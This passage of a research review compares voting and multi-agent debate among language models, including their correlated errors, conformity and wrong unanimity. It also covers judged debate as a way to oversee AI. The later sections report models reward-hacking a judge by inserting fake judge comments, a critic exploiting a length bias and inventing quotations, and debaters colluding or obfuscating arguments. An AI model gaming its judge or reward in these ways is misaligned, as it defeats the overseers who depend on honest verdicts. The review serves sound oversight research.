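The earlier example of three models, each right 80% of the time, shows how this affects agreement as a sign of correctness. The table compares independent errors with the two most extreme patterns possible when each pair of models has an error correlation of 0.5. The only possible answers are "lawful" and "unlawful", so *β* is also the rate at which all three models agree on the wrong answer.

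| | Independent | *ρ* = 0.5, most shared failure | *ρ* = 0.5, least shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three wrong (*β*) | 0.8% | 12% | 4% |
| Majority right | 89.6% | 88% | 72% |
| Unanimous answer right | 98.5% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| Share of the vote's errors found in split votes | 92% | 0% | 86% |

Both correlated panels are equivalent to 1.5 independent voters, and both are unanimous on 76% of clauses. In the middle column, voting works almost as well as it does with independent models, but every error is unanimous, so a lawyer who reads only the split votes would miss them all. In the last column, most errors occur in split votes, but voting is less accurate than using a single model. In every column, a unanimous answer is more likely to be right than a single model's answer. But the service cannot tell from *ρ* whether the probability that a unanimous answer is right is 84% or 95%.

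When a question has more than two possible answers, components can all be wrong and still disagree. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, and found 160 that every model got wrong. The models all chose the same wrong answer on some of these, but on others their choices were spread almost as widely as expected by chance, so a reviewer would have seen the disagreement.

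The same problem affects a model that checks another's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models to grade the rest. The graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The overrating was often worse when the grader and the model it graded came from the same company.

### What to measure in a given system

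To find out whether the components of its panel fail on the same questions, the advice service would need a sample of real lease clauses with answers verified by a lawyer. It should ask the questions in the form tenants use and record each component's answer as well as whether it was right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* provides right-or-wrong results for 71 models on 13,868 questions. Such data is enough to count *β* but not wrong unanimity, which requires knowing which wrong answer each model gave.

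The service could then count how often every component is wrong, how often they all give the same wrong answer, and how often the vote beats the best single model on the same budget. It should pick that model using a separate set of questions, because the top score on any one set is partly luck. Chen proposes using *β* this way before building a router. If the best model is right 90% of the time and *β* is 6%, no router or vote can gain more than four points, and the developer can decide whether that is worth the cost.

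To be 95% confident that wrong unanimity occurs on fewer than 1% of clauses, the service would need to check about 300 clauses and find no cases. For fewer than 0.1%, it would need to check about 3,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems whose failures must be extremely rare, no feasible experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

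## Does discussion correct errors or spread them?

Components may share some errors even when they answer separately. In multi-agent debate, they also read one another's answers and revise their own. This may lead a component to correct a wrong answer, or to replace a correct answer with a wrong one given by others.

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in 2023. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments showed that several rounds of discussion made language models more factual and better at reasoning, and that other researchers soon applied the method to mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. But these debates usually end in a vote, so an improvement over a single agent may come from the vote rather than the discussion.

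### Why discussion may leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects with experiments in *Debate or Vote*, then proposed a theorem to explain the results. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution defined by these weights, then draws its answer from those probabilities. Overall, its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.

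Suppose three copies of one model judge the deposit clause, which is unlawful. Each starts with a weight of 3 on "unlawful" and 2 on "lawful", so each is right 60% of the time. After reading all three answers, each copy has a total weight of 8.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
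| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 60%. The general proof is short. Let an agent have total weight *S* and belief *p* in the right answer, and let it read *n* answers from agents whose average belief is also *p*. It can expect *np* of those answers to be right, so its expected new belief is

(*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

The same holds in every later round. This makes the process a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. Individual debates move towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

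The theorem concerns each agent's average belief, not the group's vote. In the example, a vote is right 64.8% of the time before discussion and 64.2% after one round. The chance that all three copies give the wrong answer rises from 6.4% to 7.8%, because they now share a belief that leans one way or the other. Discussion can therefore make agents all agree on a wrong answer more often, even if no agent becomes less accurate.

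In the experiments, five copies of a small open model answered questions from seven tests, including ones on arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read all the others' answers.

| Model | Single agent | Vote, no debate | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
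| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

The vote did better on average. It also took far less computation because it counted only the answers the agents gave before debating. After three rounds of debate, the Qwen averages fell below the single agent's, although the paper describes debate as consistently better than a single agent.

Choi and colleagues also report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But the theorem does not explain Qwen's results in arithmetic, where a single agent was right 81% of the time, a vote 99% and a five-round debate 67%. If the debate had brought the agents to full agreement without changing their average accuracy, the group would have scored about 81%. It scored lower, so something in the debate probably made the agents worse at arithmetic.

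The pattern was less clear in other results. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate and voting nearly tied on two tests. On medical questions, agents told to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists scored about 84% after debating, compared with 82% with voting.

### What would let discussion beat a vote

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove the opposite result, that debate can do better than a vote, and report that it did so in experiments with text and images. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) present the two theorems together in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*.

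In the model of Hu and colleagues, each question has a hidden concept *θ*, such as the legal rule that settles the case. Agents use the messages *z*₁, …, *zₙ* to work out which concept is the true one, and update by Bayes' rule:

P(*θ* | question, messages) ∝ P(*θ*) P(question | *θ*) ∏ P(*zⱼ* | *θ*).

A message therefore counts for more if it is much more probable under one concept than under another. Suppose two agents say "lawful" without giving a source, and each message is 1.2 times as probable if the old statute is still in force as if it has been repealed. A third agent says "unlawful" and cites the repealing act, and this message is ten times as probable if the statute has been repealed. Starting from even odds, a reader should put the odds of repeal at 10/(1.2 × 1.2), or about 7 to 1. Choi's rule would instead add two to the weight for "lawful" and one to the weight for "unlawful".

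Yoa and colleagues trace the difference between the two theorems to one assumption, so the theorems are compatible. Choi and colleagues assume symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, and each answer counts equally. Hu and colleagues assume a correct seed, meaning that at least one message fits the true concept better than it fits any false one.

As Yoa and colleagues restate the result, a correct seed makes the next round more accurate than it would be without one, but not necessarily more accurate than the round before. Beating the vote requires further conditions, which they call mild. The agents must also recognise the better message when they read it, and the two agents who say "lawful" must not both be repeating the same outdated web page, because the formula would then count one piece of evidence twice.

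Yoa and colleagues built a system on this reading of the theorems. One leading agent answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities of the words in its answer indicate low confidence. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system solved 87.2% of 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for a debate among three agents. It used about a tenth of the debate's tokens. Its lead over the vote was only four problems, so the reduction in token use is the stronger result.

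Ordinary debate did beat voting in one of their tests, on 1,324 especially hard mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini solved 86.4% by debating and 84.7% by voting, although debating used two and a half times as many tokens.

### Weighting answers by confidence

Another way to break the symmetry is to give confident answers more weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep Choi's model but weight each agent's influence by the confidence it states, from 0 to 10. If right answers tend to come with more confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round, so the process is no longer a martingale.

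Confidence weighting can help or harm a debate, depending on whether confidence tracks accuracy. In the three-copy example, if right answers add 1.5 to a weight and wrong ones add 0.5, average belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 67.8% after one round. If the agents are more confident when they are wrong, so that wrong answers add 1.5 and right ones add 0.5, it falls to 51.9%.

Zhu and colleagues therefore train the models instead of relying on the confidence they already express. An agent's average reward is highest when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right, so an agent that is right 70% of the time does best to state a confidence of 7 out of 10. Agents are also rewarded for answering correctly after reading other agents' confidence scores, so that they learn to use them. The researchers report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and voting on six reasoning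 tests.

Untrained models may not be suitable for discussion. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that every model they tried was extremely overconfident on every test, and that debating made the models' confidence even less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Comparing discussion with reflection

Agents in a debate read each other's answers and also get more time to think. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately in *Who Convinced Whom?*. They used three small open models and 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety, of which 1,700 had a reference answer.

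Three copies of one model first answered separately, then went through three rounds in which each read its own and the others' latest responses. In a control condition called reflection, the copies went through the same number of rounds, but each saw only its own previous responses. The accuracy results cover fixed-option questions for which every copy gave a readable answer.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
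|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity: debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Llama's half-point gain in accuracy is too small to distinguish from zero. Batra and colleagues call the vote compute-matched, but it counts only the three first answers, so the debate used much more computation to gain one point. The gains for Qwen and Gemma over reflection, which took as many rounds, were also inconclusive. Llama's gain over reflection was larger, but mainly because reflection made Llama less accurate.

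Accuracy and wrong unanimity can rise together because many debates turn a two-to-one majority into a unanimous group. Groups that started with this split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. If that majority was wrong, the group's answer is no worse than before, but the dissent has disappeared. The advice service sends split votes to a housing lawyer, so each extra percentage point of wrong unanimity means that one more wrong answer per hundred questions goes out without a lawyer seeing it.

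Longer debates removed almost all the remaining independence between agents. Batra and colleagues ran twelve rounds on 600 questions. Among groups that had disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% were unanimous after debate, compared with about 36% of those that only reflected. The effective number of voters fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. The formula for that number implies a correlation of at least 0.9 between the debating agents' errors, so a third agreeing answer added almost no evidence.

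### Reasons written after the decision

A debate's transcript should help an auditor because agents explain why they changed their minds. Batra and colleagues tested whether those explanations lead to the new answers. In cases where an agent had changed its answer, they stopped the agent just after it had read the round's message and made it answer before writing any reasoning. They then compared this answer with the one the agent gave after reasoning in full.

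In debates, the two matched for 65.4% of Qwen's changed answers, 52.4% of Llama's and 48.5% of Gemma's. After reflection, they matched for only 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. So about half or more of the changes made in debates were predictable before the agent wrote any explanation.

In one control on Qwen, inserting neutral filler before the forced answer made little difference, so the number of words alone did not matter. In another, inserting the model's reasoning about an unrelated question reduced the gap between debate and reflection from 43 points to less than 5. Different reasoning can therefore disturb the early decision. But the written reasons often elaborate a choice the agent would have made anyway, so an auditor cannot assume that they caused it.

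The agents responded to the reasons they read. When Qwen agents saw another agent's reasoning without its final answer, their odds of adopting that answer rather than keeping their old one were multiplied by about 3.7. Seeing only the answer multiplied the odds by about 1.8. This gives some support to the idea that agents do more than count how many others give each answer, though persuasive reasoning can still be wrong.

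Labels also affected agents' answers. When the researchers relabelled another agent's text as the reading agent's own earlier response, without changing a word, the odds of the answer it supported rose two- to fourfold. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. A claim that the other agent had a good record on similar questions had more influence than a claim that it was a professor. To reconstruct a debate, an auditor therefore needs the exact prompts, including how the software described each speaker, as well as the speeches.

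### Larger groups and mixed groups

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested bigger groups, each made up of ten copies of a small open model. The agents answered separately in the first of three rounds. The questions were mathematics problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult university-level questions (MMLU-Hard). The study tested debate, reflection, and a condition in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote.

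| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Reflection | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

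Debate never ranked first, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as reflection. Its deficit was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral but not for Llama. Debate would have looked much better if it had been compared only with a single answer. Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled under debate, but it rose slightly more under reflection.

Debate went wrong in different ways for different models. Qwen and Llama agents converged on the same answers. On GSM-Hard, 83.5% of Qwen agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after reflection. Reading only two other agents was nearly enough to cause this, since Qwen agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 69.4% of the time with two peers and 73.4% with nine. Ministral agents agreed less after debating GSM-Hard problems. They abandoned right answers 70% of the time and corrected wrong ones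 only 10.7% of the time, so confusion seems to explain their behavior better than conformity does.

At the end of the discussion, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer to 53% of these problems, but the group chose it for only 20.7%. Lucky guesses are unlikely on problems with large numerical answers, so correct messages were often available but the group did not adopt them. However, the software cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which may have removed the steps that would have persuaded other agents, so a debate with full arguments might have gone better.

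Using different models did not preserve disagreement in Shu (2026), *Unanimity Without Persuasion*. Seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds of debate. Shu checked their verdicts by running each program against a full set of tests. The study dropped a program if any model's reply was unreadable, so only 291 remained throughout, and these were easier than average.

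On those programs, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In 96.3% of the cases where a model changed its verdict, it moved to the majority it had just seen. Before the debate, at least one model dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

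Most of the rise in unanimity did not depend on persuasion. When Shu asked the models to look again without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose 79.6% as much as in the full debate. Showing them the real verdicts without reasons raised this to 91.5%, so the arguments can account for little of the rise. Even random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69% of it, and most of the changes followed the majority among those random verdicts.

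This is hard to reconcile with the results of Batra and colleagues, whose agents, after reflecting, still disagreed on most of the questions they had first disagreed about. The studies differ in tasks and models, and Shu set the models to choose their most probable words, which leaves less random variation. It is therefore unclear how often a second look alone removes disagreement, but both results are reasons to keep the first answers.

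Shu also tested whether a checker could have used the disagreement that was lost during debate. The experiment replaced each model's vote in turn with one based on a partial set of program tests. Before the debate, this corrected the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, all involving the same two programs. After any round of debate, it changed no decisions. The benefit was small even before debate. However, one vote can reverse a majority only when the panel is closely divided. A checker with authority to overrule the panel could still reverse unanimous verdicts, but it could no longer use disagreement to choose which ones to examine.

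### Conformity and justified revision

An agent that adopts another's answer may have followed the crowd, found a real mistake or simply changed its mind. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish between these. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had each agent reconsider its first answer in three parallel runs: alone, with the other agents' answers, and with their answers and reasons. The agents were five copies of GPT-4o, and the main analysis covers 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which they had disagreed.

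Agents changed their answers 37% of the time even without seeing other agents' answers. Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing what the others chose. This happened in 960 of 3,277 cases (29.3%). Of those changes, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

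These totals understate how well the agents chose. Of the agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when alone, nearly half had no correct peer to follow. Hao and colleagues therefore compared cases with similar support for the agent's first answer. When a peer had the right answer, agents that started wrong adopted it 33.1% of the time, while agents that started right switched to a wrong answer 24.4% of the time. Following others was somewhat more likely to help than to harm, so a designer who prevented all conformity would also prevent some corrections.

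However, exchanging reasons did not make the group's majority vote more accurate. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reflection and 45.9% after the agents read each other's reasons. But individual corrections only help a vote when they change which answer has the most support, and over all 4,900 questions in the study, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Reading reasons corrected the majority vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens.

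In a further experiment, the researchers showed agents answers from four peers and controlled how many were right. The agents were right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer helped, as the theorem of Hu and colleagues implies, but agents were still usually wrong when the other three peers were wrong.

### Protecting a correct minority

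Majority voting after a debate would be more accurate if the system could identify when the minority is right. He et al. held two-round debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. After the debates, the agents were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these. The majority vote scored 74.3% overall, and choosing the dissenter's answer in those 175 cases would have raised the score to 84.3%.

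Minority Sentinel uses a small statistical classifier to decide when to overturn the majority answer, based on patterns in the debate such as whether the dissenter held its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side. The classifier overturned 48 majority answers, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. Eight of its 22 features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, but most of the gain remained without them.

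When GPT-4o read the debates and chose the answers itself, it sided with a correct dissenter in 70 cases but overturned a correct majority in 94, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points. Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered accuracy by 19 points. A method for recovering correct minority answers therefore needs to overturn majorities cautiously, because every mistaken reversal cancels a correct one.

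The gain of 1.71 points is probably too high, because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each of the six tests using the same answers they then used to score the system. A single cut-off for all six, also chosen using those answers, gained at most 1.08 points. The method also needs past disagreements with known answers, and it works only while at least one agent still disagrees. He and colleagues told one of their agents to resist conformity, which may partly explain why so many disagreements remained.

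Choi and colleagues changed the debate so that an agent's answer was locked as soon as it was right, which raised average accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B to between 82% and 84%. This shows how much a debate could gain if agents never abandoned right answers, but the method requires knowing those answers beforehand. Two practical versions used the majority as a guide. In one, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers, and in the other, agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both versions help preserve a correct majority but don't help when only a minority is right. They beat ordinary debate but averaged only 74% to 76%, slightly below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

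Before the debate starts, Zhu and colleagues generate more answers than they need and select a set with as many different ones as possible. This makes it more likely that at least one starting answer is right. Their proof assumes that starting with more distinct answers never makes a debate less likely to succeed. That assumption could fail on easy questions. For example, if eight of ten answers correctly say "unlawful", selecting one of each distinct answer removes the correct majority.

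Hao and colleagues also tested a way to discourage agents from following one another that did not rely on knowing the correct answers. It reduced both harmful and helpful changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

A simpler precaution is to save every component's first answer and run any outside check before the discussion begins, as Shu recommends. The advice service could let its models debate a clause and still send it to a lawyer if their first answers differed. This doesn't make the debate more accurate, but it keeps the initial disagreement on record as a warning, even if the models later agree.

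### Would stronger models do better?

Most of this evidence comes from open models with seven to ten billion parameters, or GPT-4o and small commercial models. Batra and colleagues say they did not test larger or closed models and do not claim that their figures apply to other tasks or arrangements. None of these debates used the strongest models of late 2026.

How often a model changes its answers varies too much between models for one model's rate to be applied to another. In the study by Hao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The GPT-4o figure of 37% would have been a poor prediction for either model.

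Greater ability could also make discussion either better or worse at correcting errors. Stronger models may be better at telling sound arguments from weak ones, which would bring their debates closer to the conditions that Hu and colleagues assume. But more accurate models also tend to share more of their errors, so when most of a group misses a question, the group may be less likely to include a model with the right answer.

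Discussion may be more useful when components hold different evidence. This may explain why debating teams beat single agents at finding information on websites in Kim and colleagues' tests, since one agent could find a page that another had missed. However, the tests did not compare debate with a vote, so they do not show that discussion produced the gain.

The loss of independence seems more likely than the accuracy figures to carry over to new models, because agents that read the same messages are all influenced by them, however capable the agents are. A developer can measure this loss in a new model by running debate, reflection and a vote with equal compute, and counting both correct answers and unanimous wrong ones.

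## Can a judge rely on what opposing AI systems argue?

Models that discuss a question without a judge often converge on a wrong answer. In a judged debate, each debater wins only if the judge accepts its side, so neither has a reason to give in before the judge decides. The judge usually knows less than the debaters, so debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

### Narrowing a dispute to one point

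In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed judged debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. They assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an opponent needs to expose only one false point in a story that the liar has to keep consistent throughout.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model writes a long change to a program, and a second model reviews it and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes only the step that calls a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different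 version from the one in use. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the whole change.

Narrowing a debate to a single disputed point can make a very long argument checkable. Suppose one debater splits each disputed claim into ten parts and the other chooses one part to dispute. After six rounds, they have narrowed an argument with a million parts (10⁶) to one, and the judge checks only that part. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take impossibly long.

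The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes what could go wrong with real debaters. A debater might exploit a weakness in the judge, and a much stronger debater might win while arguing for the wrong answer. If one debater's gain is not the other's loss, they have a reason to cooperate against the judge, which is the collusion that Drexler wants designers to prevent.

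### Early experiments: the judge could not see the evidence

The first encouraging results came from questions about long texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the debaters read the text but showed the judges only the excerpts the debaters quoted. The judges could ask questions and take as long as they liked. For comparison, other judges consulted a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with two human debaters than with one adviser, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not bring the same benefit.

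Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that both people and weaker models judged more accurately after a debate between AIs than after hearing one AI adviser. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy further. The human judges still chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 cases (17%). In debates, this was mostly because the debater on the correct side had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. With a single adviser, errors usually occurred because the judge failed to extract the key evidence. A judge who hears no contrary evidence from the adviser cannot tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it.

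The advantage shrank when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic in which no text was hidden from the judge. Debate still tended to beat a single adviser, but it did not consistently beat a judge who answered without help. It could make the judge less accurate when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. This suggests that much of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding evidence the judge lacked.

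Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. In those cases, an auditor could have found the information needed for the right verdict in the transcript, but the judge had not used it.

Comparing debate with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it is, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right only half the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. But most of debate's advantage over a single adviser disappeared when the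 judge had two advisers instead. Hearing both sides may therefore help the judge more than hearing them answer each other.

### Which judges benefit?

Newer experiments have tested people on questions that many of them already hold wrong beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges instructed to adopt personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

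*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each judge answered the question before and after reading the debate. The table compares the people with AI judges that were not told what to believe.

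| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. They started ten points higher than the debate group, so part of the debate group's gain may be a return towards the 50% expected from guessing.

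The people improved most but were still less accurate than nearly all the AI judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts from their training, so a debate added little to what they knew and could lead them to abandon a right answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how AI judges would do on questions whose answers they do not know.

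Combining several human judges helped when they voted separately. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When judges discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

An earlier study by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. This favours the truth only when those positions are correct. If both debaters are copies of a model that has a common misconception, each would probably argue better when assigned the wrong side.

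In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict whether a judge would benefit from debate. A strong model answered programming or logic problems, and a second instance of the same model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. This design is looser than a debate with assigned positions because the critic chose its own side.

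They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain over a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The last two differences are indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just reporting them. Neither was true of the other two pairs, where the judges checked much less once a critic had responded and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself.

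Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but an operator could test both conditions before relying on a judge. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. This fits the earlier result with two advisers.

### Training against a judge

Developers also hope to use debate during training, when the judge's verdicts become rewards. A model that learns from a judge may learn to please the judge instead of doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the correct answers but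 used them only to measure the results.

In the ordinary version, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic and wrote an objection. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If, for example, six favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so one could gain only at the other's expense.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Directly rewarding correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

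Two percentage points is a small gain, and the lasting accuracy matters more. A developer who does not know the right answers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they cannot stop training at the best moment.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. The judge favoured long answers, so in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. They report that the training in a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues also raised the solver's accuracy but made reward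 hacking worse.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Even a judge who cannot be fooled may reach the wrong verdict if the honest debater cannot find the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument. Suppose the dishonest debater defends a false claim by splitting it into 100 parts, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One part is false, but finding it would take more computation than either debater has. The honest debater may know that one part is false, but has to choose which part to dispute. A random choice finds the false part 1% of the time, so the dishonest debater wins 99% of such debates.

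This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. The dishonest debater does not need to know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so a debater trained to win might discover them without planning to deceive.

One 2024 solution requires the debater making the claim to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest opponent can then always win with a reasonable amount of computation. But in the programming example, the code's author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which loses much of the saving that made debate attractive.

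### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed another solution in June 2025. They changed the opponent's job so that it no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how probable it thinks each smaller claim is.
3. The prover chooses one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

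In the example with 100 parts, the estimator can give each part a 99% chance of being true. These figures imply one false part on average, which is enough to defeat the claim. The prover then has to show which figure is wrong. Challenging figures at random gains the prover nothing on average, because 99 of the 100 parts are true, as the figures imply. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins.

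The main theorem shows that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. To find suitable probabilities, the proof fixes the prover's strategy and has the estimator repeatedly play that prover against itself. The estimator only has to choose probabilities that this particular prover cannot tell from the truth, so it does not have to know which parts are true.

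An honest prover can also win, but only with what the paper calls a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument that needs all 100 of its parts to be true is unstable. If each part has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true could be anywhere from 0% to 99%, depending on how the errors are related. Even when every part is true, the prover can show only that the 99% estimate for a part is one percentage point too low, which is too little to distinguish a true claim from a false one.

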